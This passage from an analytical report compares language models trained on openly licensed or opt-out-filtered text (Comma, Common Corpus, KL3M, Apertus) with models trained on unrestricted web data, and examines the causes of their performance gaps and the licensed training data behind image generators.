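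A longer comparison found a larger gap. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens from each of nine corpora, using the same software and settings. Training on the Comma dataset gave an average score of 50 per cent across eleven tests, compared with 57 for FineWeb-Edu and 47 for the English part of Common Corpus.

The Comma dataset was again far behind FineWeb-Edu on HellaSwag, with 53 per cent against 67. It was also behind on school science, with 63 per cent against 77 on the easier ARC questions and 36 against 48 on the harder ones. It had tied with FineWeb on school science in the shorter test, and the difference is probably because FineWeb-Edu keeps the pages most useful for teaching. A developer with access to the whole web can choose text that suits almost any subject, including those in which open text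 is strongest.

Closing this gap by training on more tokens would take a lot of compute. When Nezhurina and colleagues trained on 1 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu instead of 300 billion, the average rose by only 3 points. If the Comma dataset improved at the same rate, tripling the training would close less than half of its 7-point deficit. Two other unlicensed corpora in the comparison, DCLM and Nemotron-CC-HQ, did better than FineWeb-Edu.

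Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that licensing status alone does not predict performance. Their main evidence is MixtureVitae, a corpus that several of them helped build. It averaged 56 per cent, but it contains a large amount of AI-written text from open sources. Its result therefore depends on a different kind of data from the Common Pile's and does not show that human-written open text can match web text.

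### Comma at 7 billion parameters

Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Comma v0.1-1T on 1 trillion tokens and Comma v0.1-2T on 2 trillion. They ran eleven tests on these models and on others of similar size and training length. Two of the tests, HumanEval and MBPP, measure programming. The table adds averages without those two tests, and also without HellaSwag and PIQA.

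| Model | Training tokens | All eleven tests | Without coding | Without coding, HellaSwag and PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPJ-INCITE | 1 trillion | 48.6 | 56.4 | 51.7 |
| LLaMA | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 59.9 | 55.1 |
| StableLM | 1 trillion | 54.0 | 59.9 | 55.2 |
| MPT | 1 trillion | 54.3 | 59.7 | 54.6 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 54.5 | 59.8 | 55.4 |
| **Comma v0.1-1T** | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 58.9 | 56.6 |
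| OLMo Twin | 2 trillion | 51.6 | 58.0 | 53.0 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 62.1 | 58.0 |
| **Comma v0.1-2T** | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 60.6 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 62.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 69.1 | 66.7 |

Across all eleven tests, Comma v0.1-1T ranked first of six models trained on 1 trillion tokens, and Comma v0.1-2T ranked second of four trained on 2 trillion. These rankings are the basis for the claim that openly licensed text can match unlicensed text. Without the coding tests, however, Comma v0.1-1T drops to fifth, 1.0 point behind LLaMA, and Comma v0.1-2T falls 1.5 points behind Llama 2.

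Leaving out the coding tests is fair because the lead in coding comes from the choice of data mixture. Programmers often publish their code under open licences, so plenty was available for the Common Pile, which includes a lot of it. Ordinary web corpora contain hardly any. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) ran the same kind of controlled experiment and tested the models on programming problems from MBPP. The model trained on the Comma dataset solved 22 per cent of them, while models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on C4 solved none. A developer with no restrictions could add the same open code to its web text and get much of the same benefit.

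Coding matters to customers, and the result shows that a developer limited to open text need not be weak at it. But the average without coding is a better guide to how much the restriction reduces performance, and it suggests a small loss. The last column leaves out the tests on which the Comma models do worst, and on the remaining seven both are slightly ahead of their rivals. Removing a model's worst tests always raises its average, so this is not evidence of an advantage. It does show that the loss is concentrated in the omitted tests. This confirms that the shortage of everyday writing, already visible in the models with 1.7 billion parameters, persists in larger ones.

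The paper also states that Comma v0.1-1T beat models with the same budget on more than half of the tests. This is true for the three models in its main chart, where Comma came first on six of eleven tests. The full results also include StableLM, which scored higher than Comma on MMLU, so Comma came first on five.

Differences of one or two points may have little to do with data. Nezhurina and colleagues compared their models with those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open models. Among models with the same number of parameters, both trained on C4, the Nezhurina group's model averaged 54.8 per cent and Hugging Face's 50.6, although the group's model had trained on 50 billion fewer tokens. Better training methods alone apparently raised the average score by about 4 points.

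Comma also benefited from newer methods. Kandpal and colleagues averaged the parameters of ten versions of the model saved near the end of training, a technique they took from Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3. Without this step, Comma v0.1-1T scored 53.6, almost the same as LLaMA's 53.4. If LLaMA's developers had used 2025 methods on their 2023 data, their model would probably have scored higher, and the gap on general text would be wider than 1 point.

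The comparison does show that open text can produce a useful language model. Comma was trained only on modern open text, which OpenAI did not consider in its evidence to the House of Lords, and it is about as good as what a serious commercial laboratory was producing two years earlier.

### Whether the result would hold at the frontier

Qwen3 8B is far ahead of both Comma models. It scored 94.5 on HumanEval, against 44.2 for Comma v0.1-2T, and 77.0 on MMLU, against 49.8. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of open licensing, because Qwen3 8B trained on 18 times as many tokens. But it shows that matching Llama 2 has little commercial value, especially since Qwen3 8B is itself an old and small model as of December 2026.

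Comma v0.1-2T took about 8.4 × 10²² operations to train, roughly 1/1,200 of the 10²⁶ available to a leading developer. No one has shown parity anywhere near that larger scale, and it would probably be harder for a restricted developer to achieve there because, by the scaling estimate, the disadvantage of a small corpus grows with compute.

This problem begins to appear in the longer Comma run, which went through the 1-trillion-token mixture about twice, so the model trained on some sources up to 16 times. By the repetition formula, about a third of the training on those sources was wasted.

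Kandpal and colleagues reply that this was not the best possible run of 2 trillion tokens, and that a mixture designed for that length would probably do better. That is reasonable, but their own experiments give little reason to expect a large gain. They trained two more models on 1 trillion tokens. One used different settings, and the other used a different order of material, with mostly patents in the first third of training and the best sources in the last third. The two models' average scores were 53.8 and 53.5, almost the same as the main run's before the averaging step. Scores on individual tests varied much more, with a range of 5.6 points on the harder ARC questions, so a single test is weak evidence of which mixture is better.

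Kandpal and colleagues also expect models trained on open text to improve as the supply grows. The dates of the Common Pile's documents imply that the supply doubles about every five years. At that rate, the 460 billion filtered tokens would take roughly 30 years to reach the 36 trillion that Qwen3 trained on. Researchers could speed this up by finding open text they have missed, or by reading scanned books with better software. Unrestricted rivals can use all of this text too, so a larger supply would improve a restricted developer's models but narrow the gap only if the open text replaces something that rivals currently get from unlicensed sources.

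No larger successor to the Comma models appears to have come out by December 2026. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma 1.8B, a model trained on the Common Pile, starting with a stage of 156 billion tokens. Its developers describe it as the best open model of its size on their tests, though it is weaker than the 7-billion-parameter models. It also has a different purpose, which is to supply predictions that limit how far a stronger model, trained on unlicensed text, can reproduce copyrighted work. This method could reduce copying, but a developer that refuses to train on unlicensed text could not use the stronger model.

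### A larger corpus with looser checks

Common Corpus contains about 2 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as the filtered Common Pile. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (*Common Corpus*, 2025) assembled it from government records, historical books and newspapers, research papers, code, a few large websites, and facts from the Wikidata database written out as text. Less than 2 per cent of its pages overlap with pages from FineWeb's thousand largest sites. Langlais and colleagues call this the open data paradox, since much openly licensed material sits in PDF files and archives that web crawlers rarely collect.

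Pleias trained two small models on this corpus, with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters. The larger one trained on the whole corpus once, then three times on a filtered subset about half its size. Langlais and colleagues report that the models perform comparably to others of their size, but the results vary widely by test. On MultiBLiMP, which tests whether models can tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in about a hundred languages, the larger model scored 79.7 per cent, almost the same as the 79.9 per cent for Google's Gemma 3 1B.

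The model did much worse on XStoryCloze, which tests whether a model can pick the right ending to a short story about everyday life. It averaged 52.6 per cent across 13 languages, compared with 59.4 for Gemma and 50 for guessing. Its average was slightly higher than that of OLMo 1B, which was trained mainly on English, but OLMo led by 70.4 to 61.7 in English. These comparisons are not controlled, because the models differ in design and amount of training, but they fit the pattern in the Comma results. A model learns grammar well from archives and official documents, but these contain few ordinary stories.

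The mix of languages in Common Corpus does not fully explain its weakness. It has less English than the Common Pile, which would be enough to lower its score in Kandpal and colleagues' English tests. But Nezhurina and colleagues used only its English part, and the corpus still came last of the nine they tested. Langlais and colleagues themselves say the corpus is only large enough for small models and contains no examples of following instructions. A developer would therefore need other data to turn a model trained on it into an assistant.

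The licences are also in dispute. Langlais and colleagues say that everything in Common Corpus is either free of copyright or openly licensed. In *The KL3M Data Project*, Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025) report finding a significant amount of copyrighted or restrictively licensed material in it after only a quick look. Kandpal and colleagues note that the corpus takes papers from OpenAlex, whose licence labels they do not trust, and that it does not record a licence for every document.

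*The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025), a later project, gives some idea of how much text such doubts could remove. It began with the 112 billion German tokens in Common Corpus and kept 70 billion after applying stricter rules on both licensing and quality. The paper doesn't report how much each rule removed, so by its standard, at most three-eighths of that part of the corpus had licensing problems.

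### A smaller choice of sources

Bommarito and colleagues, who are lawyers and legal scholars as well as programmers, apply three tests, in order, to each document they consider for KL3M. They accept a document if copyright never covered it, as with US federal publications, or if it has since entered the public domain. Otherwise, they accept it only if its licence allows commercial use and adaptation without conditions that a model's developer could not meet. For legal definitions, for example, they include the 1910 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary* instead of a recent one.

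Wikipedia fails the third test because it uses the same share-alike licence as Stack Exchange. Bommarito and colleagues asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, what the licence means for language models. The foundation answered that a general notice to customers would not be enough and that many AI companies might not be complying with the licence. Other lawyers may read the licence differently, but Bommarito and colleagues decided not to take the risk.

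KL3M comes from only 16 sources, but the version ready for training has about 580 billion tokens, more than the filtered Common Pile. Yet the model trained on it had the lowest average in Kandpal and colleagues' comparison, 4.6 points below the one trained on the Comma dataset, and scored 29.9 on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25. KL3M began as a corpus for legal work, so a low score on household tasks is unsurprising. Still, the result shows that a developer can satisfy a strict licence rule and have hundreds of billions of tokens, but lack text on most of the subjects a general assistant needs.

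### Open text in other languages

Outside English, most openly licensed text comes from old documents. The German Commons contains 154.56 billion tokens from 41 sources, and Gienapp and colleagues describe it as the largest openly licensed collection of German text. Three archives of historical newspapers supply 47 per cent of it, and one collection of public domain books supplies 32 per cent. The largest newspaper archive goes back to 1671. German Wikipedia accounts for 2 per cent, and scientific writing for about 0.5 per cent.

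By the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, 154 billion tokens are enough for a model with nearly 8 billion parameters. But a model trained on this mixture would contain far more information about the German Empire than about present-day Germany, and would write in an old-fashioned style. A developer could repeat the modern sources and use fewer newspapers, as Kandpal and colleagues did with patents, but that would leave much less distinct text. Leaving out the four historical collections would reduce the corpus to about 33 billion tokens, 14 billion of them from YouTube subtitles.

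Languages with fewer digitised archives have even less openly licensed text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, most of it in the public domain, along with small models trained from scratch on it. The models are meant to be limited to the language and knowledge of that period. If a developer wanted a modern Polish assistant, the same corpus would be enough to train a model of only a few hundred million parameters, and it would contain nothing about the past century.

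## Large models that honour opt-outs, and how much of their lag comes from data

Honouring opt-outs, by contrast, leaves a developer enough text to train a large model. The best-documented example is Apertus, which the Swiss team released in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters, both trained on 15 trillion tokens. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that training the larger model took 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about 80 times the compute of the longer Comma run and 7,500 times that of each from-scratch model in Fan and colleagues' opt-out experiment. Apertus trails the leading models by a wide margin. The exclusion of opted-out web pages probably doesn't explain most of that gap, but nobody has measured how much it contributes.

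### Comparing the models before post-training

Base models have been pretrained but not post-trained, so comparing them excludes post-training, a large source of differences. The table gives average scores, in per cent, from the Apertus paper. The general language average covers six tests of common sense, school science and inference. The factual average covers seven tests, most of them multilingual or about particular cultures, and includes MMLU, which is in English. The compute figures are estimated from parameter and token counts using the usual approximation.

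| Base model | Training tokens | Compute (10²⁴ operations) | General language | Factual knowledge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Apertus 8B** | 15 trillion | 0.7 | 65.8 | 56.9 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 trillion | 0.7 | 65.4 | 53.2 | 63.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 trillion | 0.2 | 64.0 | 51.6 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18 trillion | 0.8 | 64.4 | 58.6 | 71.9 |
| **Apertus 70B** | 15 trillion | 6.3 | 67.5 | 58.9 | 65.2 |
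| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 trillion | 6.3 | 67.3 | 66.7 | 75.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6 trillion | 1.2 | 67.7 | 62.0 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 18 trillion | 7.8 | 69.8 | 72.5 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 36 trillion | 6.9 | 67.8 | 69.1 | 80.7 |

Meta's Llama 3.1 models are the closest match to Apertus, with about the same number of parameters and training tokens. Apertus 8B scores slightly higher than Llama 3.1 8B on general language and 3.7 points higher on factual knowledge, but 1.8 points lower on MMLU. If honouring opt-outs seriously harmed a model of this size, the harm should appear in these scores, unless something else about how Apertus was built made up for it.

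The results are very different at 70 billion parameters, where Apertus is 7.8 points behind Llama on factual knowledge and 10.7 behind on MMLU. Their tie on general language is doubtful because it depends on a strangely low HellaSwag score for Llama 3.1 70B, below that of the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Without HellaSwag, the 70-billion-parameter Llama leads Apertus by 1.2 points.

The comparison with OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the least favourable to Apertus. OLMo 2 is also fully open, meaning that its makers publish the training data and code as well as the parameters, but they did not remove text from sites that later opted out. The 32-billion-parameter version used less than a fifth of Apertus 70B's compute and still scored 6.7 points higher on MMLU. OLMo 2's training text is mostly English, and Apertus scored slightly higher on the multilingual version of MMLU and much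 higher on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge in 44 languages.

Qwen's lead is larger but harder to interpret. Qwen3 32B was trained with about the same compute as Apertus 70B and scored 10.2 points higher on factual knowledge. Alibaba has not published the training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the lead comes from text on websites that block AI crawlers and how much from better selection, AI-written text or bought material.

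### A probable fault in training the larger model

Both Apertus models were trained on the same sources under the same opt-out rule. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised Apertus's factual score by only 2.0 points, compared with 13.5 for Llama. The larger Apertus did worse than the smaller one on two tests, scoring 70.6 against 72.7 on school science and 60.2 against 62.1 on SwitzerlandQA, a set of questions about Switzerland that the team wrote for the project. Missing web pages are a poor explanation for the larger model's lower SwitzerlandQA score, because the smaller model was trained on the same pages.

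Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. They set its peak about eleven times lower for the 70-billion-parameter model than for Apertus 8B. Models normally improve quickly in the cooldown at the end of pretraining, as Apertus 8B did, but the larger model's loss kept falling at much the same speed as before. The team thinks the larger model had not finished learning from the preceding mixture of data. They did not have time to work out how the learning rate should change with model size, or to try other values at full scale.

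This remains a hypothesis, since nobody has repeated the run with a higher rate. The data may also be to blame, since larger models may lose more when text is removed. That could explain why Apertus 70B fell short of Llama, but not why it fell short of Apertus 8B. Both causes may contribute, and the published scores are not enough to separate their effects.

### Languages, memorisation and the optimiser

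About 40 per cent of Apertus's pretraining data, which covers 1,811 languages, is in languages other than English. For Llama 3 the share is 8 per cent, according to Meta's 2024 report. The scaling law gives a rough estimate of how much this choice and the opt-outs each affect performance in English. Cutting 15 trillion tokens by 8 per cent, to represent the opt-outs, raises the loss by 0.001. Having 9 trillion tokens of English, code and mathematics instead of Llama's 13.8 trillion raises it by about 0.0055, if training on other languages does nothing to improve the model's English. It surely helps somewhat, so the true increase is smaller, but the choice of languages could easily matter more for English than the opt-outs do.

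Results by language for Apertus 8B, the smaller model, support the idea that its developer gave up some English performance to serve other languages. Global-MMLU asks the same questions in 15 languages, and the published breakdown is for post-trained models. Apertus 8B trails Llama 3.1 8B by 8.8 points in English but by only 0.8 points on average in the other 14 languages, and it leads in Arabic, Hindi and Korean.

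The larger model, Apertus 70B, does not follow the pattern. It trails Llama 3.3 70B, a later Meta model of the same size, in all 15 languages, by 13.3 points in English and an average of 15.2 in the other languages. The mix of languages in its training data therefore cannot be the main reason for the gap, and a general fault in training is more plausible.

Apertus was also trained with an unusual objective, the Goldfish loss, to limit memorisation. It leaves 2 per cent of tokens out of the loss, so the model is not trained to predict them. A fixed calculation on the 50 tokens ending at each position determines whether that token is left out, so every exact copy of a passage has the same gaps. A model reproducing the passage therefore reaches tokens it was not trained to predict and may get them wrong.

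The team tested the method on models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, each trained on 83 billion tokens. With ordinary training, the largest model almost perfectly reproduced passages that appeared 128 times in its training data. It scored about 0.97 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap on which unrelated texts score about 0.18. With the Goldfish loss it scored about 0.35, and its results on other tests were mostly slightly better than with ordinary training. In the finished Apertus models, overlap stayed close to 0.18 even for passages repeated 128 times. The method fails when slightly different copies of a text have gaps in different places. Of 10,672 passages from old books, the model could largely reproduce 22, all from works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution.

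The Goldfish loss therefore probably did not cause the lag, although the test covered only 83 billion tokens and the full run used 15 trillion. The effect of the filters for personal and toxic content is harder to assess. Software replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, which should barely affect performance. The toxicity filter could do more harm, but the paper does not report results for a model trained without it.

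Apertus should have benefited from its new optimiser, AdEMAMix, the method that turns each error into a change in the parameters. In a test with 3 billion parameters, the full Apertus recipe, which also changed the model's internal design, reached the same loss as a standard Llama-style model with 30 to 40 per cent fewer tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the recipe on the exact text OLMo 2 had used matched OLMo 2's loss with 30 per cent fewer tokens. These runs were short, and the advantage may shrink over trillions of tokens. If it persists, it could hide part of what Apertus lost by giving up data, so the 8-billion-parameter model's good results do not prove that honouring opt-outs did not hurt performance.

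### The gap widens after post-training

Users meet the post-trained models, and here Apertus falls further behind. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report these averages in per cent:

| Ability | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Difference | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 56.4 | 58.8 | −2.4 | 61.8 | 71.6 | −9.8 |
| Common sense | 63.6 | 59.7 | +3.9 | 66.7 | 62.0 | +4.7 |
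| Coding | 51.6 | 73.6 | −22.0 | 60.0 | 85.7 | −25.7 |
| Mathematics | 40.4 | 53.2 | −12.8 | 51.6 | 68.6 | −17.0 |
| Reasoning | 48.8 | 58.4 | −9.6 | 55.2 | 80.8 | −25.6 |
| Following instructions | 70.3 | 75.0 | −4.7 | 75.0 | 89.8 | −14.8 |
| Cultural knowledge | 58.6 | 58.2 | +0.4 | 61.5 | 69.6 | −8.1 |

The team ran MMLU before and after post-training, which gives an idea of when the gap between Apertus and Llama opens. Between the 8-billion-parameter models, Llama's lead grew from 1.8 points to 11.5, as its score rose by 9 points and Apertus's fell slightly. Between the 70-billion-parameter models, it grew from 10.7 points to 17.9. Answers were scored differently at the two stages, so the figures are only roughly comparable. They suggest that most of the smaller Apertus model's deficit arose after pretraining, while most of the larger model's was already there.

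The team points to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises problems whose answers software can check, such as sums and programs. Most of the rival models had this training and Apertus did not. Only 21 per cent of the 4.2 million examples in Apertus's main post-training set concern mathematics, reasoning, code or the use of software functions, while more than half are multilingual or deal with particular regions.

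SmolLM3, a fully open model with only 3 billion parameters, scored 71.2 on coding and 52.1 on mathematics, ahead of Apertus 70B on both, which shows how much good training can achieve in a small model. However, the base-model comparison doesn't cover coding or advanced mathematics, so Apertus's weakness in these areas may have begun in pretraining. Meta devoted 42 per cent of Llama 3's pretraining tokens to code, mathematics and reasoning. The opt-outs also removed some mathematical text from Apertus's training data.

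### Testing a licence filter on post-training data

The Apertus team applied a stricter data rule in post-training than in pretraining, and measured its effect. Starting from Apertus 8B as it stood after 10 trillion tokens, they trained three versions on Tulu 3, an open collection of instructions and answers. The first used the original collection, the second left out examples that overlapped with the test questions, and the third also left out datasets with restrictive or unclear licences. The table compares the second and third versions.

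| Test | Overlapping examples removed | Licence filter added |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 tests | 46.6 | 43.5 |
| MMLU | 53.8 | 39.1 |
| MMLU, strict scoring | 51.3 | 25.3 |
| Average of the other 11 | 45.5 | 45.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 47.9 | 50.1 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 35.3 | 38.4 |
| Coding (MBPP) | 31.8 | 32.2 |
| Average of 6 multilingual tests | 47.4 | 45.6 |

The licence filter lowered the main average by 3.1 points, which Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe as a tradeoff they accept between compliance and ability. But the entire loss comes from the two versions of MMLU. The model probably did not forget that much, since every version of it began with the same pretrained knowledge. The stricter MMLU test appears to count only answers in a set format, and its score fell nearly twice as far as the other test's. A likely explanation is that the filter removed examples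 that had taught the model how to format its answers. If so, a developer could recover much of the loss by writing a modest number of new examples.

The multilingual loss of 1.8 points is smaller but more evenly spread, with five of the six scores falling. The team also did not test a version with the same amount of data removed at random, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the licences from that of having fewer examples. The results do make it less likely that the licence filter explains Apertus's lag in coding and mathematics, which are among the finished models' weakest areas, because the three English tests of those skills improved slightly under the filter.

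### How version 1.5 changed the picture

The team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026 and a technical report in October. Xu and colleagues continued training the existing models, adding about 4 trillion tokens for the smaller one and 2 trillion for the larger. Images and audio made up 40 to 45 per cent of the added tokens. The architecture and the rule on opt-outs stayed the same. swiss-ai's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, the model's official description, says the team respects opt-outs "where possible".

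The extra pretraining increased compute by only 27 per cent for the smaller model and 13 per cent for the larger. Post-training changed much more, adding reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and an optional thinking mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. The new models beat their predecessors on nearly every test. Apertus 1.5 8B followed instructions better than every model the team compared it with, including models whose makers do not publish their data. A year earlier, Apertus 8B had trailed Qwen3 8B by 14 points on instruction following.

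Thinking mode raised the smaller model's scores in mathematical reasoning by up to 20 points. Users can switch it on or off in the same model, so the pretraining text is the same either way. Apertus 1.0 evidently had unused mathematical ability that better post-training could bring out, even though opt-outs had removed some of the web's mathematical text from its training data.

Apertus still lagged in some areas after version 1.5. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail those whose makers release only the parameters. In Swissinfo's September 2026 review, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Damiano Binaghi of the Swiss company Artificialy, which uses Apertus for translation, says it remains behind other downloadable models on tasks with several steps. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, found that version 1.5 gave more useful answers but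 still kept less closely to its sources than commercial models did. Liip had not used Apertus in any client project.

### Dividing up a two-year lag

Federico Magnolfi, who leads language processing at Artificialy, a company that builds on Apertus, told Swissinfo that Apertus 1.0 was about two years behind the best US models at its launch. This is one engineer's judgement, and Swissinfo gives no measurement to support it. The figure is still worth testing, because the contribution of each main cause of the lag can be expressed in months.

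| Possible cause | Basis for the estimate | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Less compute | 4.5 to 15 times less than a leading model | 13 months to 2 years |
| Less post-training | OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to o3 | Up to 11 months |
| Fewer tokens because of opt-outs | The scaling law | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Content of the blocked pages, and other data rules | No matched experiment | Unknown |

The compute estimate uses the fourfold annual growth in training compute that Kim and colleagues cite. A run of 10²⁶ operations, realistic for a leading developer in 2026, is 15 times as large as Apertus 70B's. At that growth rate, the gap is almost two years. The best models of September 2025 may have used less compute. If they used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the gap would be 13 months.

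OpenAI's o3 came out 11 months after GPT-4o and had almost the same pretraining loss, but it scored 22 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives a rough idea of how much post-training can add. Much of that improvement came from the kind of training that Apertus 1.0 lacked.

These estimates overlap, and their upper ends add up to almost three years, so subtracting compute and post-training from Magnolfi's two years would not show how much of the lag comes from data. Compute cannot explain the whole lag. Llama 3.1 70B came out 14 months before Apertus and used about the same compute, yet its base model was clearly better. The difference may come from the learning rate or from Meta's data.

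People who work with Apertus attribute some of the lag to data. Binaghi told Swissinfo that relying on verifiable public data can cause a slight loss of quality. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for South-East Asian languages, said that a truly open model cannot use some data and that its abilities suffer as a result. Teo's point concerns openness more than consent. The Apertus team publishes everything it trains on, so it cannot buy a newspaper's archive under a contract that forbids republication. A commercial developer could buy that archive and still honour every opt-out.

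Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, one of the project's directors, said in the release statement from CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing centre, that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models". The next version may help explain the lag. Swissinfo reports that Apertus 2.0 is planned for 2027, and Public AI, which offers the models internationally, expects it in "months, not years" (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026). If Apertus 2.0 is a new 70-billion-parameter model trained with a higher learning rate and the same opt-outs, and it catches up with Llama, the pages left out will have mattered little.

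### Microsoft's MAI models

Microsoft said it had trained its MAI models only on "enterprise grade, clean and commercially licensed data", which is a much stricter standard than honouring opt-outs. If that were literally true, MAI would be the strongest evidence so far that a developer can compete using only text whose owners agreed to supply it.

According to The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data*, the technical paper for the models lists Common Crawl among the data sources, as the programmer Simon Willison noticed. The paper describes the corpus as a "mixture of publicly available and licensed human-generated data" and says that Microsoft's own crawler respects robots.txt and similar controls on web pages. Microsoft therefore licensed some of its text and collected the rest on the assumption that sites that had not opted out had consented.

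The Decoder compares this to treating an unlocked door as an invitation to burglars, which is too harsh because US courts are still deciding whether such copying needs permission at all. But it is right that a page isn't licensed just because nobody has blocked it, and customers who read Microsoft's first description had good reason to think otherwise. The quoted passage covers only what the crawler does when it visits a site. It contains no promise to delete older Common Crawl pages whose owners have since objected, whereas the Apertus team did delete such pages.

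MAI is much closer to the leaders than Apertus, at least on one measure. On OpenAI's sample of its own code, the loss that thezvi reports for MAI-2 Base is about 0.06 higher than that of the OpenAI model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. At OpenAI's pace since February 2026, that gap amounts to four to five months. The sample contains only code, so it cannot show whether MAI is weaker on news or medicine. If Microsoft trained MAI-2 under the rules in the technical paper, the result shows that a developer can obey robots.txt while crawling and still be near the front. It does not show that a developer could get there by training on licensed data alone.

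OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Apple have also promised to follow robots.txt when they crawl, which is the loosest form of opt-out. If they keep those promises, a newcomer that does the same gives up little data that they can still collect. Going further, as the Apertus team did, could set a developer back.

The established companies have advantages under this rule. Few sites blocked AI crawlers before 2023, so companies that crawled the web then may still hold pages that a newcomer can no longer fetch. A newcomer willing to use Common Crawl's old snapshots can get many of the same pages. The established companies can also afford to buy text that they are not allowed to crawl.

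### Working out how much of a lag comes from data

A developer that wants to know what its data rules cost has to remove the other causes one at a time. Five comparisons, made in this order, would do most of the work:

1. Choose a rival with about the same number of parameters and training tokens. For Apertus 70B this means Llama 3.1 70B, not the best model on the market. When a rival's compute is secret, as it usually is for commercial models, the comparison can show a lag but not its cause.

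2. Compare scores language by language, on questions that are the same in each. A deficit that appears mainly in English, as Apertus 8B's does, points to the choice of languages. A similar deficit everywhere points to something else.

3. Compare the base models, and include tests of code, mathematics, medicine and obscure facts. If the developer has trained two sizes on the same text, it should also check how much the larger one gained. An unusually small gain, like Apertus's, is a reason to examine the training settings before blaming the corpus.

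4. Give both base models the same post-training and test them again. Tulu 3 is public and anyone can download Apertus and Llama, so outsiders could do this as well. Any part of the original gap that disappears came from post-training.

5. Train the developer's own model with and without the disputed text, as Fan and colleagues did. The first four comparisons can only narrow down the causes, because another company's corpus always differs in more than its treatment of opt-outs.

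The last comparison could be done with little compute. The Apertus team publishes checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. A researcher with permission to use some of the blocked text could take a late checkpoint of Apertus 8B and repeat the cooldown with and without that text. A cooldown of 100 billion tokens takes less than 1 per cent of the compute of the original pretraining, so three pairs of runs would take about 4 per cent. The same experiment on Apertus 70B would also take about 4 per cent of that model's pretraining compute and test whether larger models lose more when the blocked pages are missing.

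## Images, video, music and code trained on licensed material

Openly licensed text includes little everyday writing, which belongs to millions of different people. Ownership of music and photographs is more concentrated. Universal, Sony and Warner control much of the world's commercial music, and picture agencies hold huge archives of labelled photographs, so a developer could assemble a large corpus by signing a few contracts. Programmers routinely publish code under open licences. It should therefore be easier to avoid unlicensed material when collecting music, photographs and code than when collecting everyday writing.

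The results vary by field. In music, a generator retrained on licensed recordings leads an independent blind ranking. The highest-ranked image generator trained on licensed material was more than a year behind its rivals when it came out. A code model that excluded restrictively licensed code did well against its rivals in 2024, but no successor appears to have kept up with newer models. For video, almost all the evidence comes from the vendor.

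### Matching Stable Diffusion 2

In *CommonCanvas* (2024), Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues tried to match Stable Diffusion 2, a 2022 image generator, using only images with Creative Commons licences. Stability AI had trained the original on LAION, a collection of about 2 billion captioned images from the web. Gokaslan and colleagues gathered 67 million pictures from the photo site Flickr. Only 26 million had licences that allow commercial use, so most would fail the open-licensing test that Kandpal and colleagues applied to text.

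An image generator learns from pictures paired with descriptions, but fewer than a third of these pictures came with any text. The team therefore used BLIP-2, an existing model that describes pictures, to write the captions. This took about 1,120 hours of processor time, less than 1 per cent of what Stability AI reported for training Stable Diffusion 2.

However, BLIP-2 was trained on 400 million scraped images, and the component that interprets users' prompts was also trained on LAION. Gokaslan and colleagues argue that captions carry over very little of the original work. BLIP-2 described a picture of Snoopy, for example, as "a black and white cartoon dog with black ears". Their argument is a reasonable answer to a copyright complaint, but it may not satisfy a developer that objects to any use of work without consent.

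The team trained the Stable Diffusion 2 design on random samples of LAION. Quality on automatic measures was about the same with 10 million images as with 1.1 billion, and fell only when they cut the sample to 1 million. They suspect the model was too small to benefit from billions of images. If so, the result is weak evidence about today's larger models.

People still preferred Stable Diffusion 2 when shown one picture from each model. They chose the Creative Commons version 37 per cent of the time when it was trained on the commercially usable images, and 38 per cent when it was trained on all 67 million. A third version, which also used the non-commercial images, showed no statistically significant difference from Stable Diffusion 2, but its image network was three times as large. The team therefore reached parity by making the model bigger, and did not show that a model of equal size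 could do the same. The smaller versions were weak on faces, paintings and general photography.

A developer can now avoid the doubt over non-commercial licences by using public domain images. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a collection of about 12 million of them, again with machine-written captions. Its makers removed the names of recent artists from the captions so that a model would not appear to have been trained on work that was never in the collection.

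### Where licensed image generators stand now

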